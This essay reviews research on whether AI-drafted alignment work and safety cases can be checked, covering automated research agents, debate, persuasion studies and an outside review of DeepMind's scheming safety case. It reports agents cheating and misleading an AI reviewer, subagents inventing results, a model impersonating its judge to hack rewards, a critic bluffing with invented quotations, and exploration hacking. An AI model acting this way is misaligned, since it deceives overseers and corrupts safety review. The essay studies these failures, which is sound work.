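Spiro's comparison of the models with people is imperfect. He reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models' forecasting errors, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. He calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. When an event happens, everyone who was less than certain of it has an error in the same direction, so forecasters who guessed vaguely and never spoke to each other could still have highly correlated errors. A fair comparison would apply the same measure to people and models on the same questions.

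Consulting several models is less useful when they make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions received a correct answer from at least one of 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

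However, the developer can investigate a defeater even if only one model out of 15 raises it. This would produce more false alarms than a majority vote, but it would avoid discarding a correct objection because most models didn't raise it.

### Why testing the results is not enough

It is tempting to avoid these difficulties by judging AI research only by its results. The developer would let agents invent whatever training methods they liked and then test the systems that came out. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four Institute researchers, had already examined this idea with Tomek Korbak and Benjamin Hilton in *Automation collapse* (2024). They distinguished several levels of automation:

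- Level 1: People design the method for making an AI system safe, and AI fills in the details.
- Level 2: AI designs the method, and people check it by testing the systems it produces.
- Level 3: AI designs the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the test results.
- Level 4: People trust the AI to know when it is right, and don't check.

They set level 4 aside because it needs more capable AI than most plans start with. Their main claim was that level 2 "collapses" into level 1.

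Suppose the company with the coding assistant asks an AI to invent a training method that will stop the next assistant from tampering with anything outside its sandbox, and the new assistant passes every test. To rely on this result, the company needs a good reason to think that an unsafe assistant would have failed, because otherwise the passes are little evidence of safety. If it has such a reason, people have in effect designed a safety method and let AI fill in the details, and the method needs the same scrutiny as any other human design.

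Irving, Korbak and Hilton did not object to such a scheme, since it could still speed up research a great deal, but they wanted developers to write a safety case for the whole scheme beforehand, covering the research agent, its environment and the tests. They also suggested looking for a less automated version, which might work with weaker models and would be easier to analyse and secure.

Level 3 avoids the collapse, but people then have to judge arguments written by AI, which Bowkis and colleagues expect them to do badly. These arguments could overstate a risk as well as understate it. For example, an agent might try rewordings of a harmless prompt until one made a model misbehave, then present the misbehavior as a sign of bad intentions. A reviewer would have to understand how the agent had found the prompt to see that the evidence was weak.

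One reader asked why level 3 does not collapse too. The question is fair because people would still need a reason to believe that an AI argument they approved was sound. The levels may therefore differ mainly in what people have to check, since at each of the first three someone has to explain why the check would catch a failure.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

The most encouraging results so far come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), which reports work that Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten known failures in small models, including deception, flattery and making up facts.

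Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour and shared their scores. A separate program did the scoring, so the agents never saw the test questions. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to larger models.

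Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a direct comparison. Only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result, and their figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The trial is close to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which one agent helps make its successor safe.

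These results are good evidence that agents can do useful alignment work. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, so, as they recognise, the results do little to weaken the Institute's argument. Someone still has to decide what good scores on ten known failures imply about scheming, and the agents have no score to improve where a failure has no benchmark.

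The study also offers a small preview of three of the five reasons:

- **Volume.** The agents produced 1,601 methods, more than people could check by rerunning them. Each agent therefore had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results, and an AI monitor compared the paper with the code.
- **Correlation.** On flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic training technique. The agents were copies of one model and read the same literature survey, so this is hardly surprising. They did switch techniques on two other failures when something else worked better.
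- **Approval.** The monitors flagged 39 methods, or 2.4%, for cheating. Most of these agents had just retested the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as their best involved cheating. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that an outsider would have noticed.

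The study's summary describes the training as "largely preserving general capability". An appendix reports that scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each fall passed the study's check because, with only 200 test prompts, it could have been chance. Ten falls out of ten are harder to put down to chance, although the tests used the same prompts and several of the same models, so the results are not independent. Chen and colleagues disclose all this and explain that their check only "rules out a collapse", but someone who read only the summary would not know that the scores fell.

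### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 questions that had no benchmark. The questions came from two unpublished papers, one about the personas language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the results.

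The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and started with ideas much like the authors' own. But they abandoned their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults.

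So the same model beat experienced researchers' ideas when it had a score to improve, but failed when it had to judge for itself what good work looked like. The two studies differed in other ways, but the contrast supports the claim that current agents do badly at fuzzy tasks. The agents did not appear to be scheming. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they hid or misrepresented experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion, and the agents gave up attractive claims that their evidence did not support. In five cases a subagent, a helper that did part of the work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had been told to double-check its helpers, caught all five before the final draft.

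The rejections count against the idea that reviewers will overlook an agent's errors, at least for now. The reviewers were confident in their verdicts, and the prose was too dense to persuade anybody. But they were about the best reviewers one could have, because they had spent months on the same questions. A developer that wants to know whether a new agent is scheming can't find a reviewer who has already worked out the answer.

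The grades may also be somewhat harsh, because the reviewers had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent.

The agents also had AI reviewers. One never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its recommendation in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

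### Testing the reviewers

Neither study measured whether reviewers miss more errors in alignment research written by AI than in alignment research written by humans, the comparison the Institute's argument depends on. Alignment researchers told Transformer that they had no standard test of whether an AI system is ready to do alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train better research agents. A developer could train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, but someone would have to grade the harder tasks to confirm that it had. The developer could also break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two models debate it. People would then have to combine the easier judgements, which requires knowing what those judgements have in common.

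Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version, and its accuracy would show how much the condensation had preserved. This would reduce the amount of work reviewers have to check. But if the original conclusions all depended on a false theory, a perfect condensation would reproduce them.

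Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest for reviewers. One team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another would look for them with AI assistance. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a similar plan to give safety researchers faulty AI outputs without warning them. Its author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

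Such a contest could show how many of the hidden errors each kind of review catches. If reviewers missed simple errors, they shouldn't be expected to find subtle ones. If they caught most of the errors, the result would be less conclusive, because an agent that hides an error on request knows where it is, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that the agent hasn't noticed either.

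## Experiments on convincing answers, and debate as a remedy

Bowkis and colleagues suspect that training on human approval leaves errors where reviewers don't look. Researchers can test part of this by asking a model questions whose answers they already know, then comparing how many of its wrong answers people accept before and after the model's training on approval.

### Wrong answers that became harder to spot

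Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the model to give answers that this program rates highly.

In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of several thousand words and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts,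 and nobody told them whether the model had produced an answer before or after the training.

The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. Wen and colleagues tried two versions of the reading task, one using ratings of similar answers and one using general ratings of chatbots.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All verdicts mistaken, before and after |
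|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. This happened because the answers had changed, not because the evaluators had become worse judges. The students also kept up their effort, spending slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests for them.

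The answers changed as you would expect if training removes the faults that reviewers notice. The reading model contradicted itself less and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that students looked for first, and its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. These programs were also harder to read, so students relied on the tests instead of following the logic.

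Wen and colleagues also trained models that were rewarded for answers that were actually correct. When these models were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has some weaknesses as evidence about safety reviews. Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, not for human ratings, as a stand-in for students who rely on simple tests. This stand-in agreed with the students' verdicts almost as well as the students agreed with each other. Both models were small, and they are now old. Three minutes was also far too short to read the passage, so the evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. They were more like the customer who signed off the Nimrod case during a slide presentation than a specialist who has weeks and the full test records.

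A more recent experiment used an AI judge instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on difficult mathematics problems, with rewards based on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. After a while, the answers became less accurate even as the rewards kept rising. The model had learned to add comments posing as the judge, and well before the end of training nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human mathematician would presumably notice comments like these in a solution, so the result is mainly a warning about AI reviewers.

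Length may be a further problem for them. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tested how well panels of AI judges could tell whether a text stuck to its sources, and the panels became less reliable as the text grew longer and more complex. None of the three studies had human specialists review a long technical report, so they don't show how much worse a good engineer does near the end of such a report than near the start.

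### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with highly skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments involved 6,923 members of the public and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted about something unrelated to politics.

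The human persuaders included 132 ordinary people, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had picked the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research, and the best of them could win £1,000. Compared with the control group, the ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the tournament performers by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

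Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead vanished only when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers concluded that the AI won mainly by supplying more information faster. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

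Changing a member of the public's mind about a policy is quite different from convincing a safety reviewer. Nobody can look up the right answer to most policy questions, so the experiment measured how far opinions moved, and some participants may have changed their minds for good reasons. They also had only a short chat to go on, whereas a reviewer can pause, ask for the test records and return to the case later, and probably knows the subject. The AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0), though these were well-informed members of the public rather than experts.

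The finding about volume matters more for safety reviews, because nothing slows the AI that drafts a safety case. A real review would most resemble the experiment if the reviewer questioned an AI system in a chat instead of reading the evidence. She would then receive several hundred fluent words in reply to every doubt she raised.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system. Each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors, most of which the judge could not find alone.

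For example, one debater defends the claim that the coding assistant cannot alter anything outside its sandbox. The other, the critic, objects that the assistant can edit a build script. The defender replies that the script runs only inside the sandbox. The critic answers that a scheduled job copies the script to the company's main servers every night. The judge can settle the dispute by looking at one line of the servers' schedule, without understanding the rest of the system.

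Researchers often compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer and no opponent replies. An ordinary safety case is much more like consultancy than debate.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of earlier debate experiments as mixed. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. Safety reviewers often can't see everything the developer sees, so the favourable results are relevant to them. But debate may have helped in those experiments largely because the debaters quoted the hidden text, and a critic can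 quote a developer's test records only if the developer shares them.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between two statements before and after the exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate. Among those who dealt with a single AI consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference chance could easily explain.

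The improvement is encouraging, but part of it may not reflect learning. Someone who loses faith in a misconception and then guesses will be right half the time, so guessing alone could have raised accuracy from 41% to 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not have gained this way. Even after a debate, more than two in five verdicts were wrong. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they report a p-value of 1.0 for that rise, so it gives no statistical support for the claim.

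Several human judges did better than one, reaching 65.3% when the researchers weighted and combined their votes. Letting judges discuss their answers was riskier. In panels of similar judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when those who were right had been more confident. The effect reversed in diverse panels. If safety committees behave the same way, colleagues with the same training could talk the only engineer who noticed the build script out of the concern.

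### When a critic helps an AI judge

Debate helped AI judges less reliably than it helped people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, it raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They had one model solve a programming problem or logic puzzle. A critic, free to agree or disagree, assessed the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. With three of five pairs of models, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on an F1 score that weighted correct and incorrect solutions equally, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. With the other two pairs, debate made no measurable difference.

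Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs without a benefit, the judges summarised the objections instead of checking them, and they checked the solution much less often than they did without a critic. A company that adds an AI critic to its review could therefore end up with less checking. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a company could test whether its own critic and judge meet the two conditions by trying them on problems with known answers.

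Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so leaving them out would save money and reading time.

### Training the critic to win

The debaters in those two studies had no special training in debate. If a developer rewards a critic for winning, the critic might learn to mislead the judge as well. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to their mathematics experiment. One model played both parts, with "Alice" solving the problem and "Bob" arguing that the solution was wrong. The judge's votes decided how they shared the reward.

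With Bob in the game, Alice did not develop the habit of impersonating the judge. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as they had been at the start, and Alice's accuracy did not fall. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model directly on the correct answers. The stability matters more than the slightly higher peak, because on a problem with no known answer, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop the training then.

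However, this worked only when Bob's critiques had a length limit. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless the developer restrains it. Limits of up to 150 words were enough here, but a subtle flaw in a safety argument may take more words to explain.

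Bob also learned to object to almost everything. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob was rewarded only when Alice lost, and rarely conceded by the end of training. Against a weakened judge, Bob bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. The judge did better when Alice could reply, so rebuttals may be more useful after training than Elasky and colleagues found without training.

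In a separate trial, the researchers gave Bob the correct answers as a training signal. Bob learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the truth. An AI critic may therefore recognise that a safety argument is wrong and still fail to convince the reviewer.

Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Both groups used mathematics because they could look up the answers. Kenton and colleagues recognise that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a plausible one when nobody knows the answer.

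### A safety case built on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before it relied on debate. They imagine an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends out something like a research paper, and starts again after the company resets the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faking results. To prevent it, the company trains the agent through debate to give correct answers.

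The safety case makes four main claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
- That share stays within a set limit while the company uses the agent.
- The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The argument therefore puts an upper limit on how often the agent is wrong, but does not show that it is never wrong or that it has good intentions. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and the limit is 0.5%, at most about ten of them should be wrong. That would rule out sabotage that needs at least 50 coordinated wrong actions, but not sabotage that needs only one false sentence in the final paper. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be, so whether the argument works depends on how many errors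 sabotage requires.

The third claim depends on continued training. An agent that behaves well in training may behave differently once in use, so the company would keep running debates on its answers and actions and retraining it on the results. The company would also run several debates on each finished paper and use the paper only if it passed all of them.

The first claim depends on exploration, because an agent can learn from a reward only if it tries the behaviour that earns it. If the agent knows a strong counterargument but never uses it in training, training cannot reinforce honest use of it. Researchers call this "exploration hacking". Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the agent is not passing up large rewards in this way. They call the lack of such evidence a "major gap", because nobody yet knows how to get it robustly.

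The fourth claim holds only where the stakes are low, meaning that a few bad actions cannot cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues think this could be true of a sealed data centre, but probably not of the most dangerous superhuman systems. The whole argument also depends on human judges not being systematically wrong about the questions they decide. Random mistakes would largely cancel out during training, but the agent would learn to exploit a bias that many judges share. Buhl and colleagues expect this assumption about the judges to be one of the hardest parts of the case to support.

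They concluded that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and left some of the evidence boxes in their diagram blank. Leaving a gap blank is better than filling it with the word "Tolerable", as the Nimrod team did in the hazard log.

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release. This applies less to this sketch than to most, because the sketch starts with how the company trains the agent and continues while the company uses it. However, it works through only one of the three kinds of harm it identifies.

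### A flaw that neither debater can find

A judge cannot read every branch of a very long argument, so in one form of debate the defender splits the argument into smaller claims and the critic chooses one to attack. They repeat this with the chosen claim until what is left is small enough for the judge to check. This works if a critic who knows that the argument is false can find the false part.

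Suppose that Alice claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it, when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. She sorts every number that could be the smaller of the two into ten groups and claims, for each group, that it contains no divisor. Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But finding the divisor would take today's computers far too long, so neither he nor Alice knows which claim it is. Bob has to guess, and nine times out of ten he attacks a true claim and Alice wins the debate, even though her conclusion is false.

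This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose unplanned in experiments on debate. A safety argument could have the same weakness. An AI system might defend the coding assistant with a thousand plausible steps, one of which makes a false assumption. A critic might have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because a similar assistant has already escaped, but be unable to say which step is wrong. A review that accepts only defeaters would have to dismiss the objection because it isn't specific enough.

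One solution is to make Alice write out the entire argument in enough detail for a person to check any part of it. This removes the need to search, but it loses most of the time savings that debate was supposed to provide.

### Estimating instead of searching

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give Bob an easier task. He estimates how likely the claims are to be true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim where she thinks his estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They split that claim and repeat the process, and a person judges the last claim. Alice's reward for correctly identifying an error in Bob's estimates grows with the size of the error.

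In the prime number example, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten claims is false but that he doesn't know which. He therefore gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and judges Alice's conclusion false, because it needs all ten. To gain from this, Alice would have to find a claim for which 90% is badly wrong. She doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, for which Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she splits that claim into ten, he will probably be off by about one point, and after another split by about a tenth of a point, so hiding the flaw now gains her almost nothing.

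Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can generally keep Alice from gaining by dishonesty, using only moderately more computing power than she does. The computing power he needs rises very steeply with the number of claims in each split, so Alice has to split her argument into a few parts at a time. The proof also assumes that the person who judges the last claim gets it right.

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only under two further assumptions. She has to know the answer to every claim that she puts forward. Her argument also has to be stable, which means that small doubts about the separate claims must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, then

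probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a lower value of ρ (the Greek letter rho) means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies have found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which makes ρ equal to 4. For an argument that needs all ten of its claims, ρ is 10, because a 10% doubt about each claim could be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

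Safety cases often need every claim to hold. The coding assistant's case, for example, fails if either the code or the sandbox is unsafe. Such arguments are less stable than a survey of many studies, and the difference grows with each round. The proof guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. After five rounds, this minimum is about one in 4,000 if ρ is 4, but only one in a million if ρ is 10. Training would have to be precise enough to respond to rewards this small.

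If Alice has no stable argument for her claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but a developer with a safe system would not get approval if the only argument for its safety were unstable.

The July 2026 version of the paper adds that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error, caused by the preprint's definition of stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed it. The debate safety case requires a mathematical proof that its protocol works, and Buhl and colleagues wrote it with this protocol in mind. A proof is about the most checkable kind of evidence a safety case can contain, and specialists still needed time to find the mistake.

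### From one answer to a whole safety case

Experiments have shown benefits from debate only on questions with known answers, and nearly always with judges who had to decide one narrow point at a time. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only whether a critic gives a weaker judge a more accurate view of a single answer, which is just one of the things the debate safety case needs.

Reviewing a whole case requires many such decisions, and even a good judge will get some wrong. Suppose a safety case has 50 true claims, and debate leads the judge to reject a true claim 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the judge will reject at least one claim in about 92% of such cases. The company would soon learn that most rejections are false alarms, and might start to overrule them. It would then probably overrule correct rejections too, because they would look like the false alarms.

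Debate could help most with omissions, because a critic rewarded for finding a missing build script has a reason to look for it. But the critic needs access to the system as well as the document. The critic also has to read the underlying reports, which the Nimrod's independent adviser failed to do.

The experiments on persuasion and on debate both suggest that length limits help. Human debaters could match the AI when it had to write as briefly as they did, and the trained critic stopped exploiting its judge when it had a word limit. Short disputes over checkable points seem to suit a reviewer better than long, one-sided arguments. But some dangers appear only when several findings are read together, and even a judge who decided every dispute correctly would still have to combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues think debate cannot do this for her when the evidence shares a hidden assumption.

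## The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming

Buhl and colleagues wrote their debate safety case for an imaginary company. Google DeepMind has published a safety case for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a group of outsiders spent three months looking for faults in it. People rather than an AI system wrote this safety case, so the review serves here as a baseline. It shows how much work a careful review of a well-presented argument takes, and what it finds, before AI drafting makes the job harder.

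Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published the case in May 2025, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming.

### Two capabilities, at least one missing

DeepMind first argues that a model with the wrong objectives would need two capabilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge. DeepMind then argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, citing the model's poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

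If severe harm requires both capabilities, a model that lacks either one cannot cause it, and DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's objectives are good. But the argument cannot make its conclusion more certain than its first step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first step has an 80% chance of being right and the tests make it 99% certain that the model lacks one of the capabilities. The argument then supports its conclusion with a probability of about 79%, and perfect tests would raise this only to 80%. The model might still be safe if the first step were wrong, but the argument would not have shown it.

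In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praised the safety case before criticising it. They found the argument clearly presented and the tests thoughtful, commended DeepMind for publishing the tests, and thought the company had been unusually open about some of the safety case's weaknesses.

### Six people, one day a week

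The review team's six members each worked about one day a week for three months, which is roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They knew about safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top-level claim before the review started, and could comment on a draft near the end. METR, a non-profit, had more contact with the developer when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

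The team used Assurance 2.0, which aims to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. An author has to justify every step from a claim to the narrower claims beneath it and explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim. Reviewers examine the argument for safety, then the doubts about it, and then the remaining risk. Bloomfield, one of the method's developers, also co-wrote the review, so the review's favourable verdict on the method is not independent.

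The reviewers also followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. This is a good way to counter an author's confirmation bias, but a team with that aim will find something wrong with almost any document. Because they reviewed only one safety case, nobody knows whether they would have approved a sound one.

### Fixing the scope

Barrett and colleagues first had difficulty establishing what DeepMind was claiming. The top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the case did not define "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers thought a developer should at least state what scale of harm its safety case covers. To continue the review, they adopted their own threshold of losses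 above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in a single incident.

DeepMind also wrote that the case applied to "internal deployment", but did not make clear whether this meant within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. The scope affects how much evidence the case needs, because a model that helps a few researchers has far fewer ways to harm the public than one that can change software on billions of phones.

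The safety case was also vague about how long it would remain valid. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable change that would invalidate it sooner. Developers want their models to plan well and understand their surroundings, so DeepMind would probably be strengthening the capabilities that the argument relied on the model lacking.

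The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on a release or had meant it as research, and they judged it by the standard for a release decision. Criticising it for lacking a full set of engineering records is harsh if it was only a research sketch. But DeepMind cited it in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public summary of the model's properties and tests, where readers could easily take it for more than that.

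### A premise without its threat modelling

DeepMind reasoned that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because people do. In the diagram of the argument, this premise reads "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and the evidence listed for it is "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found a short paragraph asserting that ordinary supervision had prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. DeepMind's paper described three kinds of sabotage by a model, but it contained no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies to support the premise about people.

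This is probably the review's most important finding. Readers would take the label to mean that someone had done an analysis, as with "Tolerable" in the Nimrod's hazard log. There is no sign that DeepMind meant to mislead anyone, and it had itself listed several objections to comparing models with people, including that a model acts faster and that its supervisors may check it less. But someone who read only the diagram would have thought the premise much better supported than it was.

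The citations for situational awareness had a similar weakness. DeepMind cited two works for the claim that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. One of them, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that don't need situational awareness, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training. The source was real and relevant, but it supported the claim less than the citation implied.

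### How strong the counter-examples are

The reviewers then looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. They chose two:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

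Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it was not severe harm by their definition. The CrowdStrike outage almost certainly met that definition. The reviewers give an estimate of $2 billion or more for losses in Britain alone, though the article they cite has a more cautious headline, that the outage "could cost" the British economy "up to £2.3bn".

Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a saboteur has to find a harmful change that will pass review and may have to avoid suspicion afterwards. The accidents show that harmful changes can pass ordinary checks, but they do not show how much stealth deliberate harm requires.

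However, the reviewers understood from DeepMind that it had deliberately worded the top-level claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Accidents are fair evidence against that assumption. One clear case is enough to refute the word "cannot", but it would not refute the weaker premise that ordinary oversight usually prevents severe harm.

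Société Générale may be a better example, though the reviewers mention it only in an appendix and give no details. In 2008 the French bank reported a loss of about €4.9 billion, which it blamed on a trader who had hidden unauthorised bets. His conduct was deliberate, and the loss was well above the threshold. But DeepMind could reply that he had needed stealth to hide the bets, and the dispute would then be about whether his stealth was "top human-level".

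### Modelling the system and its hazards

DeepMind had mostly tested the language model by itself. An employee would use it as part of a larger system, with instructions, stored memory, software tools, automatic monitors and people who approve its work. The reviewers described such a system as having eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them. A model that knows little about its surroundings can learn about them from its instructions or memory, so a test of the model alone could underestimate what the whole system can do.

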